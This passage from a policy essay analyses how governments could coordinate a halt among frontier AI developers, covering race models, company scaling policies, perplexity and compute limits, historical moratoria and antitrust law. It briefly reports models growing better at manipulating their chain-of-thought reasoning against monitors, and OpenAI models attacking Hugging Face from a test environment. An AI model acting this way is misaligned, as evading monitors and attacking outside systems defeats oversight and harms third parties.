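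Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that a close race is the most dangerous kind when all the teams know each other's capabilities. The teams in their model make one choice and can't wait for better knowledge, whereas a player in the later model can wait. So a government can't assume that a smaller gap always raises the risk or always lowers it.

The later model also contains something like an assurance game. Stafford and colleagues find that when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate, players may avoid the riskier versions only if they expect each other to do the same.

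Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, both players held off using the most powerful version when each attempt had more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but always used it when the chance was below about 17 per cent. A partial fix that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore raise the overall risk. If a halted developer publishes a half-finished safety method, a rival might decide it is safe enough to go ahead.

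### Rivals under one government and under several

The US government can penalise every American developer, so it can plan for a prisoner's dilemma even if some developers would gladly hold back. It can also collect their capability data in confidence. Their capabilities are only weeks or months apart, which makes the link between how far ahead a leader is and what precautions it takes especially relevant.

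The enmity between developers is harder to judge. A company loses sales when a competitor succeeds, but it still shares in the benefits of safe AI. However, a developer that thinks its competitors are careless will behave much as if it hated them.

When a race crosses borders, no single authority can punish everyone, and governments may compete as well as companies. Enmity then varies more than it does within one country. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with an American weapon, while Russia might. By that reasoning, Developer C, which is in an allied country and 20 weeks behind, is a good candidate for an arrangement based on assurance. Its government may agree that catching up isn't worth cutting corners, though C's shareholders may not.

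A's halt could make Developer D, in China, more willing to take risks if D had no hope of winning from 39 weeks behind but some hope from 31. The theory doesn't specify how long A's halt would have to be to have this effect.

Secrecy makes assurance harder to provide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Few of them could have competed at the frontier, but with so many possible entrants, it is hard to be sure that everyone who matters has stopped.

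A leader can offer a laggard a trade that holds without an enforcer if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model such a pact, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. When the prize for winning is large, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within certain limits.

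### What companies promise if others hold back

A company's published conditions for stopping could in principle show which game it thinks it is in. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the old policy included a commitment to pause.

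In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) included an appendix on competitors. The appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, covers three situations.

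| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it thinks its lead is significant |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level can make such an argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
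| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay covers the competitor a halted developer fears most, which is a close one with weak or unproven safeguards. The promise to delay while in the lead also ends when the lead does, and the appendix doesn't define how many weeks count as significant.

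Anthropic has promised to make its safety case before going further if it is clearly ahead of everyone, so a competitor's halt could require it to do that instead of extending its lead. With several American developers close together, one halt would rarely leave Anthropic that far ahead.

Both promises to delay apply only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research. METR's estimate of a doubling within a year comes close to the second test. But the estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's test compares progress with a period before AI contributed much to research.

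The rewrite divided even people who follow the company closely. An advocate of the change argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that earlier versions had always let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post replied that the old text read as an unconditional policy, so making it conditional was a massive change. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't.

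That last objection matters most for coordination, because others will believe a conditional promise only if they expect the company to keep it when the condition is met. Anthropic has shown that it will rewrite a promise that becomes too hard to keep. Still, a promise the company can keep may be more useful than a stricter one it would abandon.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This provision doesn't require OpenAI to stop when a rival halts out of caution.

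In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Axios describes it as the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. The promises in Anthropic's own policy depend on evidence about competitors, a weakness that a shared mechanism could address by supplying that evidence. But the mechanism has not been built, and the call alone does not stop any developer from training.

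### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, and says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

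Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI said in its endorsement that the need for pacing would come "at some point in the future". According to Axios, Altman told reporters that he had discussed that need with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

These endorsements are some evidence of assurance-game preferences, since a company that wanted to race whatever others did would have little reason to ask for a way to slow down. But signing takes little effort, and a company might sign to look responsible. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes a count in which signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. xAI was missing. If every other company will hold back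 only when all its rivals do, one company's absence is enough to stop the plan.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that some signatories want to slow down soon, while others only want the option to do so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi, complained that phrases such as "may need" played down the danger. thezvi thought the vagueness was necessary to get so many signatures.

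Five weeks later, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote their own letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The employees had asked the government to act, but the lawmakers called on the companies to work together. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Who stops first

Suppose three developers each promise to halt if the other two do. All three keep their promises whether they all halt or all keep racing. Such promises can sustain a joint halt once it exists, but they can't start one, because each developer is waiting for the others.

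OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to halt in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to stop. Anthropic's policy allows this because it also lets the company pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

A government could break the deadlock by collecting the promises and setting a common start date. Each developer would tell it in confidence which rivals would have to stop, for how long, and what evidence it would need. Once the conditions were compatible, the government would announce, if competition law allowed it, that all the developers would halt on the same day. No developer would have to stop first, though each would still need proof that the others had stopped.

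The answers would also help governments separate real conditions from excuses. "We will stop for six weeks if these three companies do" is a condition that a government can try to meet. A demand for strong evidence about every competitor that might soon catch up is much harder to satisfy, especially if those competitors include Chinese developers. A company may have good reasons for asking that much. But if it won't name the rivals or the evidence that would satisfy it, the government should assume the company will keep racing, and rely on enforcement.

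## Deciding what rivals must refrain from, and for how long

A common start date is useful only if every developer knows what it has to stop doing on that day. A government could restrict five things: starting a larger training run, passing a set level of capability, using a new model for AI research, releasing it, or taking over the halted developer's chips, staff and customers. Each restriction burdens rivals, even those that have done nothing wrong, so the reason for the halt should guide the choice. If officials halted the developer because customers could misuse its model, they have little reason to stop rivals from training models. If the model was dangerous even when used only inside the company, delaying rivals' product launches would not help much.

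### Limiting the size of training runs

A limit on training runs keeps a rival from building a stronger base model while the halted developer waits. Regulators can set the limit in floating-point operations (FLOP), the number of arithmetic steps in a run. A developer can work out that number before the run starts, so a regulator can refuse permission in advance instead of judging a finished model.

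The limit could also rise over time. *Excessive AI growth rate yields little socio-economic benefit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 58 per cent, a year. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Under the post's schedule, OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029. The post argues that society would have lost little from the delay, because companies change their workforces slowly.

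Models can improve without larger training runs, so a rival could obey a limit on pretraining and still get ahead through reinforcement learning or better algorithms. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) noted that capabilities kept rising even as companies reportedly struggled to gain more from scaling up pretraining. Anthropic's delay has a similar gap, since Amodei admits that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

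A law could instead limit all the compute a company uses to make models more capable. Amodei suggests this as one way of controlling the pace of frontier development, but someone would have to distinguish capability work from safety work on the same chips. He prefers a power, described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up.

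### Capability limits and OpenAI's perplexity measure

A capability limit directly restricts the capabilities the government is worried about, and developers far below the limit can carry on as usual. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in a similar way, as moderating when a jurisdiction's developers build models above a specified level.

The drawback is that somebody has to measure capability, preferably before a model exists. Open Philanthropy's *Capability evaluations are not on track* calls existing tests for risky capabilities inadequate, partly because models soon score too high for a test to distinguish between them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it.

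An OpenAI proposal may avoid some of this. *People must remain in control of the future* argues that there should be adjustable limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to locate the thresholds.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training and assigns a probability, p, to each token (a fragment of a word) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over the passage, so lower scores mean better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score ln 2, or 0.69.

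OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for several of the company's models. The probabilities below follow from the scores if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
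| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Those tools are becoming less reliable. Pachocki argued in September that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and are growing smarter even without writing out their reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

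He concedes that scores are hard to compare across companies, because developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's scores come from a fixed sample of its own code and that no other developer's figures are available. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average score per token. An evaluator could make scores more comparable by giving every model the same secret text and calculating the score per character. Differences in training data would still affect the results, since a model trained mostly on code would do better on code.

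Pachocki also acknowledges a more serious weakness, which is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have let OpenAI develop all its reasoning models up to GPT-5.2. thezvi also quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who still considered perplexity a much better measure than compute alone because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute.

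Perplexity has two other weaknesses that affect where to put a limit. It does not correspond to any particular task, so officials can't infer from a score which danger to expect. It also has an unknown floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. Limits spaced at equal intervals would then allow increasingly large jumps in capability.

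Perplexity therefore looks more useful as a trigger for closer inspection than as the only limit. Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS. UA.News notes that OpenAI hasn't said what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

Amodei's waiting period would restrict only one use of a new model. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more powerful model to make later models more capable. An agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear chain reaction from running out of control. It would give people time to study each model before it speeds up the development of the next one.

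The effect of a wait between generations of models depends on how long a developer takes to build each one. If building a generation takes T weeks and the wait adds W weeks, the developer can complete 52/(T + W) generations a year.

| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 weeks | 13.0 a year | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

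The wait therefore has the most effect if AI makes development very fast, which is what Amodei fears. The table exaggerates the slowdown, because staff and older models can keep working on the next generation during the wait. The wait would also do less if progress came mainly from spending on chips. Some critics of METR's study of Anthropic suggested that it does, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

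Anthropic's own rule requires a delay of only 14 days. Amodei says even that limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that the company may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

The hypothetical case suggests why a company might accept a 14-day wait on its own but ask for a law before accepting a 60-day one. A finishes a model 8 weeks before B finishes an equivalent one. If only A waits 14 days, it still has 6 weeks in which no one else can use such a model for research. If only A waits 60 days, or about 8.6 weeks, B can start using its model first. If a law makes both wait 60 days, A keeps its 8-week lead.

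Officials would have to define "significantly more powerful", or a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones. They would also have to decide what counts as safety work, since a model that finds bugs in training code may make training both safer and faster.

The drawbacks are harder to estimate. A Hyperdimensional post, whose author works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, supports laws against AI controlling the development of its successors without human oversight. It also warns that fear of self-improvement could lead governments to restrict the ordinary, long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, caution that slower progress could delay new cures and other benefits, but they favour preparing now through policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

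### Restraining releases

A ban on release protects the public from misuse and keeps rivals from selling better products than the halted developer's. Outsiders can easily see a breach, but the definition of release has to cover access for selected partners, which Anthropic and Google have both used, and downloadable weights, which a developer can't take back.

Anthropic has postponed launches until the programs that flag misuse improve, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post hostile to Amodei's plan. A government could use the same condition to decide when to lift its restrictions on B. Until then, customers would go without better models, including customers who need them to defend against hackers.

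A release ban does nothing about the danger from unreleased models. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any customer could use them. Rivals could also keep training throughout the ban and launch a much stronger model on the day it ended.

### Chips, staff and customers

If developer A halts, chips are the easiest of its resources to protect. A government could bar rivals from renting the capacity that A gives up during the halt, and define that capacity by A's existing contracts. Unless A kept paying for the chips or the government rented them, the data centre's owner would lose money on the idle machines.

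A ban on hiring A's staff would be much harder to justify. It would mainly hurt the employees, who might want to leave because their projects have stopped. Agreements between companies not to hire from each other also raise legal problems. A can instead try to keep its staff by offering bonuses for staying or interesting safety work, neither of which limits anyone's choice of employer.

Customers need the same freedom, especially if a government has switched off a model they rely on. A milder rule would let B serve them but forbid contracts that bind them after A's halt ends. Customers would lose some discounts, and the rule would protect A only if they wanted to come back.

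### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose using test results to decide when rivals must stop. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
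5. Each developer resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds.

The paper describes four ways to organise this. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions, share a single auditor whose findings apply to all of them, or obey a law that requires tests and pauses. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but warn of practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law.

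In the hypothetical case, the third step protects A because B stops as soon as A's model fails, instead of continuing for another 8 weeks. It also gives A less reason to hide a bad result. But the scheme could tempt A to report a danger just as B is about to overtake it, so an independent evaluator should confirm the finding before anyone else has to stop. "Related work" also needs a clear definition. A failed biology test might justify stopping B's work on biological capabilities, but probably not its work on a new coding assistant.

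### How the length of a halt decides whom to bind

If A stops completely, the time a rival takes to catch up is its gap divided by its speed, where 1 is the normal speed. At normal speed, B catches up after 8 weeks, C after 20 and D after 39. A government that wants A to stay ahead must therefore restrict more developers as the halt gets longer.

| Length of A's halt | Rivals that would overtake A if left free |
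|---|---|
| Up to 8 weeks | None |
| Over 8 and up to 20 weeks | B |
| Over 20 and up to 39 weeks | B and C |
| Over 39 weeks | B, C and D |

If B rents A's freed chips and becomes 25 per cent faster, it will draw level after 8 ÷ 1.25 = 6.4 weeks. A six-week halt would leave A only half a week ahead. After 12 weeks, B would have made 15 weeks of normal progress and be 7 weeks ahead instead of 4. Keeping the chips from B would give A another 1.6 weeks before B caught up, a modest gain compared with stopping B's training.

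If A slows down instead of stopping, B needs longer to catch up. At half speed, A loses half a week of its lead every week, so B takes 16 weeks, or about 10.7 if it also has the extra chips.

When B stops matters as much as how long the halt lasts. If officials need 4 weeks to bind B, A's lead will already have fallen from 8 weeks to 4. Any government planning to use such an order should have it ready before a halt begins.

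Which restraint the government chooses also affects who bears the burden of the halt. Suppose A's 12-week halt begins when its model reaches a dangerous level. The government could make B stop on the same day, or let it continue until it reaches A's level.

| What B must do | A's position at the end | Time B spends beyond the level where A stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 weeks behind B | 4 weeks |
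| Stay at or below A's level | Level with B | None |
| Stop on the same day as A | 8 weeks ahead of B | None |

Both restraints keep B from going beyond A's level during the 12 weeks, but under the capability limit B reaches that level after 8 weeks. To keep B from reaching a dangerous level, officials would have to set the limit a little lower. The capability limit is fairer to B, which gets another 8 weeks of useful work, but A loses its entire lead and has a good reason not to halt next time. If the model by Armstrong and colleagues is right, a close race may also make both developers less careful afterwards. Stopping both developers at once preserves A's lead but holds B back, even though B has not built anything dangerous. I expect B's lawyers to stress that, but a government that relies on voluntary halts has a good reason to accept it.

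Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about who has to take part. It wrote that a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. In the hypothetical case, a halt needs labs in other countries to take part once it lasts more than 20 weeks. Shorter halts need only domestic rivals, provided that the developer has correctly estimated how far behind each rival is. If C is really 12 weeks behind, a 15-week halt needs an ally's help.

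### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have suspended dangerous work before, though not in a commercial race like this one. In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

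The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have respected it. The pause ended after about 31 weeks, at the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975. Scientists there agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for riskier work, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

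No laboratory clearly gained during the moratorium, since competitors were postponing the same work. But the later rules helped Genentech, a company founded in 1976. It was outside the health institutes' authority and used synthetic DNA, which faced fewer restrictions than natural human genes. In 1978 it produced human insulin in bacteria before a Harvard team that had travelled to a high-security laboratory in England to do its experiments.

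The second moratorium concerned H5N1 bird flu. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including both men, promised a 60-day pause in work on making the virus more transmissible. They continued the moratorium until January 2013 while they waited for governments to settle safety and funding rules.

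Even then, they asked researchers in the United States or with American funding to wait until the US government had finished its rules. Scientists in countries that already had rules could start earlier. Fouchier and Kawaoka also benefited because they had already finished their main experiments and could publish the results in 2012 while follow-up work was on hold.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but the moratorium bound them only by their own declarations. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960 and had carried out four tests by the end of April 1961.

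The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. A series that big must have taken months to prepare. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not begin a new series in the atmosphere until April 1962, so the Soviet Union had gained a head start. France, a US ally outside the agreement, had meanwhile gained a bomb, and its tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to leave. The Soviet government cited them as a reason for its own tests.

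The most useful comparison between the flu research pause and AI is its length. The flu researchers planned to stop for about 9 weeks but stopped for about 53. In the hypothetical case, a 9-week halt would require binding only B, but by week 53 both C and D would have overtaken A. A government should therefore choose which rivals to bind based on how long a halt could last, even if it hopes for a shorter one.

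### Ending the halt

A fixed date is the simplest way to end the halt. Companies can plan around it, and B can see that the order won't become a permanent handicap. But the problem may remain when the halt ends, and developers may use the halt to prepare a rush of new training, much as the Soviet Union prepared its nuclear tests. An end date also wouldn't satisfy everyone who supports restraint. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

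Ending the halt when developers pass a safety test ties its length to the reason for it. OpenAI proposes such a test, with monitorability as the first criterion, while Anthropic combines a date with its own judgment and will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. However, some developers may pass before others. If B passes more than 8 weeks before A, it will overtake A while obeying every rule. The government may want to reward good safety work in this way, but A should know about the possibility before agreeing to halt. If everyone had to pass before anyone restarted, a weak developer could hold up the rest, perhaps deliberately.

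A third approach, modelled on Asilomar, is a staged restart in which low-risk work resumes first. AI developers could begin with smaller runs on isolated computers, then move on to full training, internal use and release, with a check before each step. The stages lengthen the effective halt. If A and B train at half speed for 8 weeks after a 12-week stop, they lose another 4 weeks to C, which makes the effective halt 16 weeks. C would need 20 weeks to catch up.

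A combination seems best for a halt that starts with one dangerous model. The government would set a review date well before the next unbound rival could catch up, test A and B against the same published standard, and restart them in stages. It would also require any developer to give notice before leaving the arrangement early. If the problem remained at the review date, officials could extend the halt, but they would first have to bind C or accept that C might take the lead.

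Somebody other than the developers should decide when the halt ends. A could claim to have solved its problem as soon as B was about to overtake it, and B has good reason to want an early restart. Researchers themselves ended the DNA and flu moratoria, although many wanted to get back to work. Amodei would give an agency the power to set capability thresholds and extend waiting periods.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker. thezvi supports audited risk reports but asks who would audit them and decide whether they were good enough. thezvi also doubts that anyone could write requirements that an unwilling company couldn't get around.

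Splitting the decision between an independent evaluator and the agency would limit the damage that one bad regulator could do. The evaluator could report whether each developer had passed, and the agency could then decide whether to allow a restart and publish its reasons. The law must also specify what happens if the agency fails to decide. Letting the halt lapse could allow dangerous work to resume, while extending it could keep a safe developer idle. I think the halt should continue by default, with a quick right of appeal, if the model might cause a catastrophe, and should lapse if the danger is smaller.

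## Binding the other developers in the same country

In the hypothetical case, Developer B overtakes Developer A in any halt longer than 8 weeks, and both companies answer to the same government. That makes B the most urgent rival to bind and the easiest, because the government can do it without foreign help. Leaving B free would also make it hard to recruit allies, because Developer C's government would have to ask its own company to give up business while another American company took A's place.

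Restraining B should also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker models to distil and, as AI Futures Project adds, less advanced algorithms to steal.

B might stop because it made an agreement with A, or because a government orders it to. American law, which governs most frontier developers, treats these two cases very differently.

### Why an agreement to stop may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They usually follow the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output are illegal per se, which means a court will condemn them without hearing why the companies made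 them.

If A and B promise each other to stop training, they are two competitors agreeing not to develop or sell a product. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could see this as a limit on output and therefore illegal per se. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court has put in that category.

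The agreement might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that it was too dangerous for their profession. A and B would make much the same argument about AI.

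Companies that agreed to pause would have some defenses against an antitrust claim. Courts may avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, and American courts have little experience with AI pauses. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that supports a larger legitimate project. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence.

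Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes slowing down collectively from investing jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it does little to protect A, because B may not plan to stop.

The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange their pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. The last column of the table adds what each version would do for A.

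| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Protection for A |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because B can carry on |
| Developers sign a contract to pause after a failed test | High, and possibly illegal per se | Good, if B keeps its word |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work | Good, if B keeps its word |
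| A law requires the pause | None | Good, if the government enforces it |

Felstead points out that an effective private pause needs commitments, notices, verification and penalties, and that these would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. A court might apply the rule of reason if the companies used a shared auditor with objective tests, but they could not count on it.

Informal approval from officials wouldn't protect developers from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have had no immunity even if officials had known of their price scheme and tacitly approved it. If a government collects conditional promises from developers and then names a common start date, it should set that date by a legally binding order.

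The Justice Department also cannot protect the companies simply by declining to sue, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all bring cases. Private parties who win can usually collect three times their losses. A's customers might sue over a delayed product years after the administration that encouraged the halt had left office.

### Joint research and the proposed safe harbours

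Congress has already relaxed antitrust rules for companies that do research together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. Partners who notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, and may recover their legal fees if they win.

The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research findings, so A and B could probably design a joint red-teaming programme that qualifies, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But the Act does not cover agreements that restrict how a partner markets or provides its products, or most restrictions on a partner's other research. A joint halt to release or training would therefore probably fall outside it. That would not automatically make the halt illegal, but A and B would lose the Act's protection.

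Felstead suggests amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers, if companies agree on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. Courts would then have to judge such an agreement between A and B under the rule of reason, but could still find it unlawful.

An antitrust exemption would go further. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. It would let one developer warn another about a dangerous capability. But the draft covers "information or assistance", and a promise to stop training may not count as either.

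The Justice Department and the FTC could act without Congress by publishing guidance. Their 2000 guidelines created "safety zones" for collaborations that held no more than 20 per cent of a market, or that faced at least three independent research efforts that could substitute for their own. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks the FTC may be willing to replace them, since its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, voted against the withdrawal. But the old limits would not suit a halt, because a halt works only if nearly every close rival joins.

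A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, a statement of how the department would probably respond to a particular plan. Guidance and reviews can influence judges, but they bind only how the agencies use their own powers.

Developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson replied that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet developers and suggested that existing law already allowed safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said much the same.

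Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In a European case, for example, carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid fines of about a billion dollars. Another expert preferred direct regulation of AI to any change in antitrust law.

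Companies may well need no exemption to share test results or warn each other about attacks, as the officials say. But A also needs a reliable promise from B to stop, and that form of cooperation has the least legal protection. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability levels, because developers that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring.

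### Powers the government already has

The June suspension shows that an export control can cut off all users' access to models, but this happened only because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. If B could separate them, it could keep serving American customers under the same order, and its American staff could keep training new models. Export controls are therefore an unreliable way to stop release and a poor way to stop training.

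Their legal basis is also uncertain. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded to know the order's legal basis and that the legal technology company Legion LegalTech sued. When the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, it reserved the right to reconsider.

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order asking frontier model developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The final order is voluntary and states that it does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for developing or releasing models, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. It would give officials time to examine B's next model but no power to block it.

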